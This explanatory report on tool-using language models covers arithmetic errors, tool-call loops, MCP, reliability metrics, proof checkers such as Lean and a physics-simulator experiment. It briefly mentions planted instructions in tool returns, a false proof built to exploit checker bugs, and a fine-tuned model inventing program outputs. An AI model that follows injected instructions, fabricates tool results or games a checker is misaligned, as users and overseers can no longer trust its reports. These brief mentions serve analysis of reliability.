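# Tool-Using Language Models and Their Reliability: Physics Simulators, Web Browsers and Other External Resources

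## Tool-using language models and the meaning of reliability

A tool-using language model can call outside software, such as a physics simulator, web browser, code interpreter or database, and read the result before it answers or acts. Examples include a chat assistant that looks up today's news, a coding assistant that runs tests on its own changes, and a customer-service system that issues refunds. Developers add tools to give a model abilities it did not get from training and to correct its mistakes. But a model with tools can also fail in new ways, since it may call the wrong tool, ignore a good result or trust a bad one. Whether tools make AI systems more dependable is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what "dependable" means.

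### What a language model does alone

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words or short groups of digits. The model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it. To write an answer, it picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Training stores the model's knowledge in a large set of numbers, called weights, which do not change afterwards. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a study of how models learn to use poorly documented tools, lists three resulting limitations: the model's knowledge is frozen, it cannot act in the world, and it is often unreliable at operations as simple as adding numbers.

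*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two random numbers of equal length and writing only the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Most errors were of two kinds: the model misaligned the two numbers' columns, or it mishandled a carry in a borderline column, where the digits sum to 9 or 10. Together these account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. Errors on borderline carries are roughly independent of one another. If a model errs on each with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

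Errors in multiplication can be hard to spot. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models, the best of which solved 60.8%. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the difficulty to training. Some digits of a product depend on digits far apart in the problem. Models trained in the ordinary way do not learn these long-range links, but a model trained with a special procedure did.

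Recent facts are a simpler case, because a model's weights cannot contain what happened after training. Provider documents collected in *Re-Search* (2026) give knowledge cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also misreport its own cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that state too early a date and also invent events from long after their training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, on facts that had changed after its training cutoff. Without web search, Luna answered 23.3% of open questions about these facts correctly. With search, 93.5% of the answers it committed to were correct.

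Models are also weak at predicting what physical objects will do. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) took models that accept both images and text and trained them by letting them act in a simulated environment. The models improved at the task they practised, but did not reliably improve at related tasks with the same physical principles. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that skill at reasoning in language does not make a model robust at physical prediction.

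### One tool call, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of model training, describes three tools for a cinema assistant. Suppose a user asks when *Star Wars* is showing near postcode 60614. The trace below uses Lambert's tools, but the identifier and times are invented.

1. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, places the tool descriptions in the model's input along with the question. Each description gives a name, a purpose and the arguments the tool accepts. `search_movies` takes a title. `get_showtimes` requires a `movie_id` and a `zip_code`.
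2. The model writes `search_movies("Star Wars")`. This is a tool call, and so far it is only text.
3. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and appends the tool return to the model's input: `{"movie_id": "m117", "title": "Star Wars"}`.
4. The model reads the longer text and continues from it. It now has the identifier that the other tool needs, so it writes `get_showtimes(movie_id="m117", zip_code="60614")`.
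5. The scaffold executes this call too and appends the return: `["18:30", "21:15"]`.
6. The model writes an ordinary sentence with the two times and no further call. The scaffold takes the absence of a call as the signal to stop, and shows the sentence to the user.

The whole loop fits in about ten lines of code. The model writes the calls, and the scaffold executes them without interpreting their content. Each step can go wrong. The model may name a tool that does not exist, or fill in the wrong postcode. Software can force a call into the correct format, but a well-formed call with the wrong postcode will still run. The model may also miscopy `m117`, or stop after step 3 and make up the times. The return enters the input as more text. It may be false, and any instructions it contains look to the model much like a user's request.

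A model can learn to use tools in several ways. Prompting puts a few worked examples in the input and leaves the weights unchanged. Imitation trains the model on recorded demonstrations of good tool use. *Toolformer* (2023) uses self-labelling, in which the model generates its own training examples by inserting tool calls into ordinary text. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model attempt whole tasks and makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Lambert explains that developers usually exclude tool outputs from what the model learns to predict, so that it learns to write the calls but not their results.

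### The reason-act-observe loop

An agent is a language model that repeats this loop, deciding after each result what to do next. The best-known form of the loop is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads an observation. An ordinary agent chooses from a set A of actions that its environment can carry out. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language and a thought is an element of L. A thought changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it joins the text that the model reads at the next step, so the model can use it to record a plan or a failed search.

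The original ReAct experiments used Google's PaLM-540B, with a handful of human-written examples in the prompt and three actions for using Wikipedia. `search` returned the first five sentences of a page, `lookup` returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` submitted the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing without a tool. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a claim is true, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for chain-of-thought prompting.

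The kinds of error changed more than the scores did. In a hand-labelled sample from HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% came from faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. The best scores, 35.1% and 64.6%, came from combinations that switched between the tool and the model's own knowledge when one seemed to be failing.

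ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With the best prompt it completed 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In the experiments reported in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), however, the interleaved thoughts were not the source of the performance. The examples in the prompt closely resembled the test problems, and small changes to them, such as substituting synonyms, disrupted the results. This is a serious objection to prompting, the method ReAct used, but a weaker one to the loop itself, which developers now train into models directly.

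### A common format for tools

Model providers use different formats for tool calls, and without a shared standard, developers have to write separate connecting code for each outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that supplies one format for all of them. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026). In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados writes that a model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out. Under MCP, a small program called a server connects to a service, such as a calendar or a database, and publishes its tools. The AI application sends a `tools/list` request to see which tools are available and a `tools/call` request to use one, for example with the tool name `search` and the argument `{"q": "otters"}`. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main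 software packages.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification separates malformed requests, which a model can seldom repair, from failures inside a tool, such as a date in the wrong format. Applications should return tool failures to the model, marked as errors, so that it can correct the call and try again. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call. Since July 2026 the protocol has kept no memory between calls. A tool that opens a shopping basket, for example, returns an identifier that the model must include in every later call. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden memory because the identifier is visible to the model. MCP standardises how calls are sent, but it does not ensure that the model picks the right tool or interprets the result correctly.

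### Four kinds of tool

The survey *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) sorts tools by function into perception, action and computation, and notes that one tool can serve several functions. For example, a database query can read a name, insert a record or calculate a square root. For questions of reliability, it helps to distinguish a further kind of tool, one that checks the model's own work and returns a verdict.

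Search engines, browsers and database lookups supply information that may be false or out of date. The model often has no independent way to tell, because it called the tool for knowledge it lacked. It may also fail to use a good source that is available. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It said yes, citing an old article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

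Code interpreters and simulators rarely get a calculation wrong, so errors tend to come from what the model sends them or what it does with the result. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its long additions became almost perfect. The remaining errors arose when it did not use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. Using a simulator takes more judgement, because the model must first choose a useful experiment. The benchmark *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 26 tools for pushing objects, advancing time and taking measurements. The model must use them to work out, for instance, which sphere is hollow from the way it rolls. Even when models knew the physics, they often failed because they answered too early or used the simulator's results inconsistently.

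Proof checkers, test suites and validation rules can catch only the errors that someone has written them to detect. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline in which an agent serves customers. The tools reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. But the airline's booking tool doesn't check how many bags the agent charges for, although the written policy sets the allowance. An agent that relies on error messages to find its mistakes will therefore miss an incorrect baggage fee.

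Finally, some tools change the world, for example by sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. Repeating a failed search does little harm, but retrying a payment that only seemed to fail may send the money twice. MCP has optional labels that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether a repeated call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a label is missing, the default is the riskier answer. The labels are only hints, though. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers point out in a March post, a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so anyone who needs a guarantee should restrict what the tool can reach.

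### What reliability means

Agents are usually scored by their average success rate, which leaves out much of what a user needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a fuller account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

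Consistency means that the system does the same thing when given the same task again. If a customer sends an identical refund request twice, the system should not approve it on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. An agent is not robust if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails at "end my plan", or if it gives up as soon as a tool is slow to respond. Predictability means that the user can tell in advance how likely the system is to fail. If an agent says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred bookings, about eighty should turn out right, so the user knows how much checking to do. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means that failures do little harm. Sorting a customer list badly and deleting it are both failures, but the bad sort is less harmful because the user can fix it in seconds.

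A capable system can still be unreliable on any of these counts. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. They also leave out deliberate attacks, which matter a good deal for any tool that returns text written by strangers. A single tool can improve one dimension of reliability and worsen another. For example, a code interpreter makes long sums more consistent but may also let the model delete files.

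Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, capture part of consistency. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, while pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Pass@4 is relevant to a programmer who has a dependable test and can discard three bad attempts, while pass^4 is relevant to a bank whose agent must handle the same request correctly for four customers.

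Researchers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Researchers then average the estimates over all tasks, but the average does not show whether failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in some of them. For example, an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of exactly 80%.

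Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. On the shop tasks in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but succeeded on all eight attempts only about 25% of the time. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have succeeded on all eight attempts about 2% of the time. So it must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly at all, and a user would want to know which tasks it handles dependably.

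### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show which problems a model could solve with an interpreter or a proof checker but not alone, and under what assumptions errors accumulate. Comparisons of the same model with and without a simulator or a browser measure how much the tool helps on average, for that model and the tasks tested. Training experiments examine whether tool use appears when developers reward only success, and how much of it they have to build in. Tests that offer a model irrelevant tools, or none at all, measure how often it makes unnecessary calls or invents a tool or a result.

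Experimenters can measure how far a model trusts a tool that is wrong by planting false or hostile content in the tool's output. They measure consistency by repeating runs and robustness by deliberately breaking tools. Incidents on real computer systems show what agents do with real permissions, including harms that no test designer thought to look for. These incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

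## What theory predicts, tested with code interpreters and proof checkers

A tool can carry out a computation that a language model could not complete in text, and it can check an answer the model has produced. Theory describes both uses fairly precisely. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that tools let a model reach solutions it otherwise could not, and tests this with a Python interpreter. Elementary probability shows how errors build up over a long task and how much to trust a check.

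### What a tool makes reachable

Lin and Xu compare a text-only model with the same model connected to a tool. Given a question x, a model assigns a probability to every possible trajectory y. A trajectory is the complete text of one attempt, including any tool calls and returns. The support of a model p is the set of trajectories it could produce at all:

supp(p) = {y : p(y | x) > 0}

Empirical support leaves out trajectories that are too unlikely to matter in practice. For a threshold ε, such as one in a million, it is:

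supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ ε}

These definitions come from earlier work on the limits of RL. Wu and colleagues showed that RL on a text-only model can make existing trajectories more or less likely, but cannot add one whose probability was zero. Lin and Xu prove that, for some ε and some family of problems, a tool-using model's empirical support contains all of the text-only model's and more.

The argument for "everything" is short. A model with a tool can leave it alone and write whatever the text-only model would have written.

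For "more", Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary function H that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. It is an idealised version of the hash functions used in cryptography. Suppose that answering a question requires stating H(x). The model with the tool calls H and copies the result. Reasoning cannot help the model without it, because nothing about the input predicts the output. That model has to guess all m bits, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the two models are otherwise identical, the probabilities of a correct trajectory y* are related by:

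p_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) × 2⁻ᵐ

If m is 20 and the tool-using model produces y* half the time, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts. With a threshold of one in a million, only the tool-using model has y* in its empirical support.

Most real computations are not random oracles, and a model could in principle work through them in writing, but Lin and Xu argue that it would run out of tokens. A Python loop that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the checks takes at least one token per number, and ten million tokens is about 600 times the 16,384-token response limit in their experiments. They call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of carrying it out within that budget, counting the prompt and the tool returns. For any B, there is a problem size at which the written version no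 longer fits but the program still does.

### What the proofs leave open

The random-oracle proof depends on the threshold because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every string some positive probability, so even a text-only model could guess a hash by luck. The tool raises that chance from negligible to usable, which is what users care about.

A more serious gap is in the claim that the tool-using model keeps all the old solutions. The model can ignore its tool, so each old solution still has some positive probability, but the theorem requires that probability to stay above ε, which is not guaranteed. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Python tool to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, and tested it on the competition problems of BeyondAIME. The model made almost no calls,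 yet its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0% and its pass@4 fell from 79% to 68%, so merely offering the tool made some correct text solutions less likely.

Training can have a larger effect. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen3 model only on examples of tool use, its accuracy without the tool dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs, made up their output, and ran out of tokens in 44% of its attempts. Mixing ordinary text solutions into the training examples brought accuracy back to 49.0%.

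The budget argument also has limits. It applies to a particular strategy, and a problem may have more than one. A model that has no room to write out ten million additions can still add the numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The argument also counts tokens but ignores running time. A program that tries every 256-bit key is only a few lines long, but no computer will ever finish running it. Finally, the data have to reach the tool. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, a single library call solves a system of 1,000 linear equations using a constant number of tokens. This works if the million coefficients are in a file or follow a simple rule. If the model has to type them into the program, using the tool saves far fewer tokens.

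Both proofs assume a tool that is deterministic and correct. In an informal appendix, Lin and Xu argue that noisy tools also expand the support, since a search engine that only sometimes returns the needed fact still gives the model a chance of obtaining it. That seems right, but it concerns only which solutions the model can reach. A tool that sometimes returns corrupted output could add new correct solutions and still lower the average success rate.

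### Lin and Xu's experiment

To test the theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems while it had access to Python. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working in text alone. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and from Omni-MATH-512, which has 512 very hard olympiad-level problems. Each model made up to 256 attempts per problem.

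| Problems | pass@1, Python | pass@1, text only | pass@256, Python | pass@256, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

Pass@256 is the better test of the theory because it approximates which problems a model can solve at all. The model with Python was ahead on all three sets, although its lead on AIME was two problems in one year and three in the other. Omni-MATH-512 provides stronger evidence. The model with Python solved about 79 of its problems (15.4% of the set) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on about nine (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. The model with Python could therefore still solve most of the problems that the text-only model could, but perhaps not all of them.

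The models differ in training as well as tool access, since only the model with the tool had extra RL. This may not matter much for pass@256. In earlier studies, RL on text tended to narrow the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts, so the original model is a reasonable baseline. The difference in training matters more for pass@1, because RL usually raises single-attempt accuracy with or without a tool, and some of the 15 to 17 points may come from it. The limit of 16,384 tokens also probably hurts the text-only model more, since working in text uses more tokens. A higher limit might shrink the gap, as we would expect from the budget argument.

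Lin and Xu found that Python helps even with problems that don't reduce to calculation. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. The advantage from Python was largest on the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about nine points at pass@256 on those that depend most on mathematical insight. They attribute this to the tested model also using code to explore. In one example, the task was to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, that allow a certain polygon with m sides of one length and n of another. The model reduced the geometry to an equation, wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs, and gave the program's output, 940, as its answer.

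That program looked for a solution by checking whether a function changed sign between the ends of an interval. A change of sign guarantees a solution, but a function that crosses zero twice within the interval has the same sign at both ends, so the test can miss solutions. Python ran the method exactly as written, so whether the method was sound depended on the model.

Using tools more does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Lin and Xu also trained a version of the model with an incentive to call Python earlier. On AIME 2025, it first called Python after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and it ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the version without the incentive.

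### Moving the arithmetic into code

The idea of handing calculations to an interpreter predates these theorems. In *PAL*, short for program-aided language models, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's Codex with a few worked examples whose reasoning was written as Python code. One of their questions concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold ones. The model writes a program that assigns these quantities to variables and combines them, and the interpreter runs it once to produce the answer. The model never receives the result, so PAL is simpler than the reason-act-observe loop of later agents.

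On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% by reasoning in text and 72.0% with PAL. Gao and colleagues then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Text reasoning fell to 23.1%, while PAL still solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 questions they checked, the text reasoning was nearly identical with and without the large numbers, so the main problem was arithmetic.

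An interpreter cannot correct a wrong plan. In Gao and colleagues' example of text reasoning, a word problem about loaves of bread, the model subtracts the six returned loaves instead of adding them and answers 62 instead of 74. If the model had written the same mistake as code, Python would also have computed 62.

A similar mistake appears in Cheng and colleagues' work with much stronger models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was counting patterns that remain distinct after allowing for 32 symmetries. The method averages over the symmetries, and the result must be a whole number, but the model got 2420/32, or 75.625. It called Python only after that, and it wrote its mistaken assumptions into the program. The program rounded down without warning, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

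Cheng and colleagues trained this model to call Python throughout its reasoning, first by imitation and then by RL. They tested the resulting model, TRICE-30B, with and without Python, allowing eight attempts per question. This isolates the tool's effect better than Lin and Xu's comparison does, because both conditions use the same weights.

| Problems | Original model, no tool | TRICE-30B, no tool | TRICE-30B, Python |
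|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

The tool raised scores by 8 to 17 points. Training had not weakened the model's text reasoning, so an artificially poor baseline does not explain the gain. TRICE-30B with Python also scored 4 to 11 points higher than Qwen3-235B, a text-only model roughly eight times its size, on the three sets where Cheng and colleagues compared them. But all the problems are competition problems with short answers, so a model that does well on them may still fail at a task with many dependent steps.

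### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 98%, a 20-step task succeeds 67% of the time and a 100-step task 13% of the time.

A code interpreter can shorten the chain. If one program replaces all twenty written steps, it improves on them if it is right more than 67% of the time. This is part of why an interpreter helps so much with long calculations.

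A tool can also reveal errors as they happen, for example when a program crashes or a test fails. Suppose a share d of wrong steps gets noticed, and the model retries a step until nothing seems wrong. Let s be the probability that the step ends up right. Either the model gets it right at once, or it makes an error, the tool reveals it, and the model is back where it started:

s = p + (1 − p)ds

Solving for s gives:

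s = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p = 98% and d = 0.9, s is about 99.8%, and all twenty steps succeed 96% of the time. The retries add less than 2% to the number of attempts. A tool that reveals only half the errors would raise the chance that all twenty steps succeed from 67%, the rate without a tool, to 82%.

These numbers hold only if the model's errors are independent, both from one step to the next and from one attempt at a step to the next. Real errors often are not. If a model has misread the task, it will probably make the same mistake when it tries again, so retrying helps much less than the formula suggests. Dependence between steps, however, can raise the success rate. If the 2% of errors all fell in the same few tasks, the chain would succeed 98% of the time without any tool. The repeated runs of the GPT-4o shop agent in τ-bench showed this kind of clustering. The formula also assumes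 that retrying does no harm, which is true of a calculation but not of a bank transfer.

### How much a check is worth

The same algebra shows how far to trust an answer that has passed a check. Let p be the probability that an answer is correct before the check, and f the rate of false acceptance, that is, the share of wrong answers that pass. If every correct answer passes, Bayes' rule gives:

P(correct given accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

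This is the retry formula with f = 1 − d, because a wrong step that nobody notices is a wrong answer that passes.

If a model is right only 1% of the time, 10,000 answers will include about 100 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 5%) will pass the 100 correct answers along with 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct only 17% of the time. If f is one in a million, an accepted answer is correct 99.99% of the time. Even a model this unreliable can therefore produce very reliable results if the checker is strict and someone is willing to run about a hundred attempts per success.

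A check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/f. Harder problems need stricter checks. If only one attempt in a million is correct, a check with an f of one in a million brings the odds to about even.

The value of f depends on both the checker and the source of the wrong answers. A test suite may catch nearly all of programmers' accidental mistakes, but far fewer of the mistakes that remain when a model searches for anything that passes. Using several checkers helps. Two independent checkers that each accept a wrong answer one time in a thousand will both accept it one time in a million, but the second adds much less if they share a weakness.

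### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Proof checkers come closest to the strict case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians. A user or a model writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid, regardless of who wrote it or how. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

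Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. No person could read that much closely, so anyone who trusts such a proof has to rely on the checker.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as AI-written. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, and states that all its zeros apart from the negative even integers have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it since 1859, so the prior probability that any new attempt is correct is tiny. By the formula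 above, only a checker with an even smaller f could make such an attempt credible.

The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that the statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that the proof was valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

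*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports checks of a proof that has 175,187 modules and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Some runs ended without a verdict. Older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, and another checker ran out of steps on five modules until Sutherland raised the limit. Such failures delay verification but do not let a false theorem through.

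However, Lean's own rate of false acceptance is not zero. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated error. If the two checkers failed independently, they should very rarely fail on the same proof. But this proof was built to pass both, and Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's error. De Moura, who created Lean, still regards independent checkers as sound protection, as long as people keep them up to date. His team had a fix ready an hour after the report of Lean's bug.

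Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker works. Con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is somewhat circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, which has a separate compiler. An error would now have to affect both compilers in the same way to go unnoticed. Both programs accepted the Riemann hypothesis, so a mistake in checking it is by now very unlikely.

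### Whether the statement means what it should

The remaining risk is that a checker has verified the wrong statement. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake does little damage, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and look like a success.

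With the Riemann hypothesis this risk is small. The formal statement takes only two lines: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Its definitions come from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory have vetted them. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

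Other results are harder to check. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. A reader who wants to understand what the Lean code proves must read about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them came with Lean code, but for about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "the main theorem is proved" would have been wrong in about 13% of cases, a far larger source of error than any fault in the kernel.

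A written proof can also be wrong even when the formal statement that comes with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an argument that wrongly factorised the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

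Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. The researchers do not claim that the lemma is false. Lean has verified the theorem OpenAI formalised, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version of the lemma still has to check its proof by hand.

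## Experiments that add a physics simulator

A physics simulator has the same limitation as a proof checker, because it works out what happens in the scene it receives even if the user asked about a different one. The best-known early experiment largely avoided this problem by using questions that a program could translate reliably. Later experiments use open-ended tasks and video, where setting up the right simulation and interpreting the result are much harder.

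### Mind's Eye

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) connected language models to MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how objects move and collide. Liu and colleagues started with a mistake by GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, which said that the heavier of two dropped baseballs would land first. They argued that text is a poor source of everyday physics because people rarely write down what everyone can see.

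In their system, a small language model called the converter turns each question into a scene description. MuJoCo simulates the scene, and a short program reduces the outcome to a one-line hint. A second language model, which needs no extra training, then receives the question and the hint and gives an answer. The software runs a simulation for every question, so the answering model never decides whether to use the simulator. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can use a simulator's result, but not whether it would request a simulation on its own.

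### One question, step by step

In one sample question, Jason throws two baseballs, X and Y, horizontally from the same height. The balls have the same mass, but X starts with a greater horizontal velocity. Which one hits the ground first? The steps below follow Liu and colleagues' description of the system, but the height of 5 metres is invented.

1. The converter writes a scene file in MuJoCo's format. The question contains no numbers, so the converter supplies them, using 10 for a "greater" value and 1 for a smaller one. Ball X gets a horizontal velocity of 10 metres per second and ball Y gets 1. The last line of the file records the type of scene and the quantity the question asks about.
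2. MuJoCo runs the scene. Each ball falls for √(2h/g) seconds, where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Horizontal velocity does not appear in the formula, so both balls land after about 1.01 seconds, X about 10 metres away and Y about 1 metre away.
3. The program looks up the quantity named in the last line of the file, ignores everything else, and fills in a ready-made sentence: "Two baseballs take the same time to hit the ground."
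4. It adds "Hints:" before this sentence and "So the answer is:" after it, and appends the result to the question.
5. The answering model continues the text, ideally by writing that both balls land at the same time.

### Results on UTOPIA

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, UTOPIA, to test the system. It has 39 sub-tasks in six scenes: motion under a force, friction, free fall, projectiles, collisions and slopes. Each sub-task has 100 questions, for a total of about 3,900. Like the baseball question, these compare two objects without giving numbers, so a model cannot succeed by plugging values into a memorised formula. MuJoCo generated the correct answers.

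The table gives average accuracy for three models. GPT-3 175B is the full-size model, GPT-3 1.3B is more than 100 times smaller, and InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Each model answered with no worked examples in its input ("zero-shot") or with five ("few-shot").

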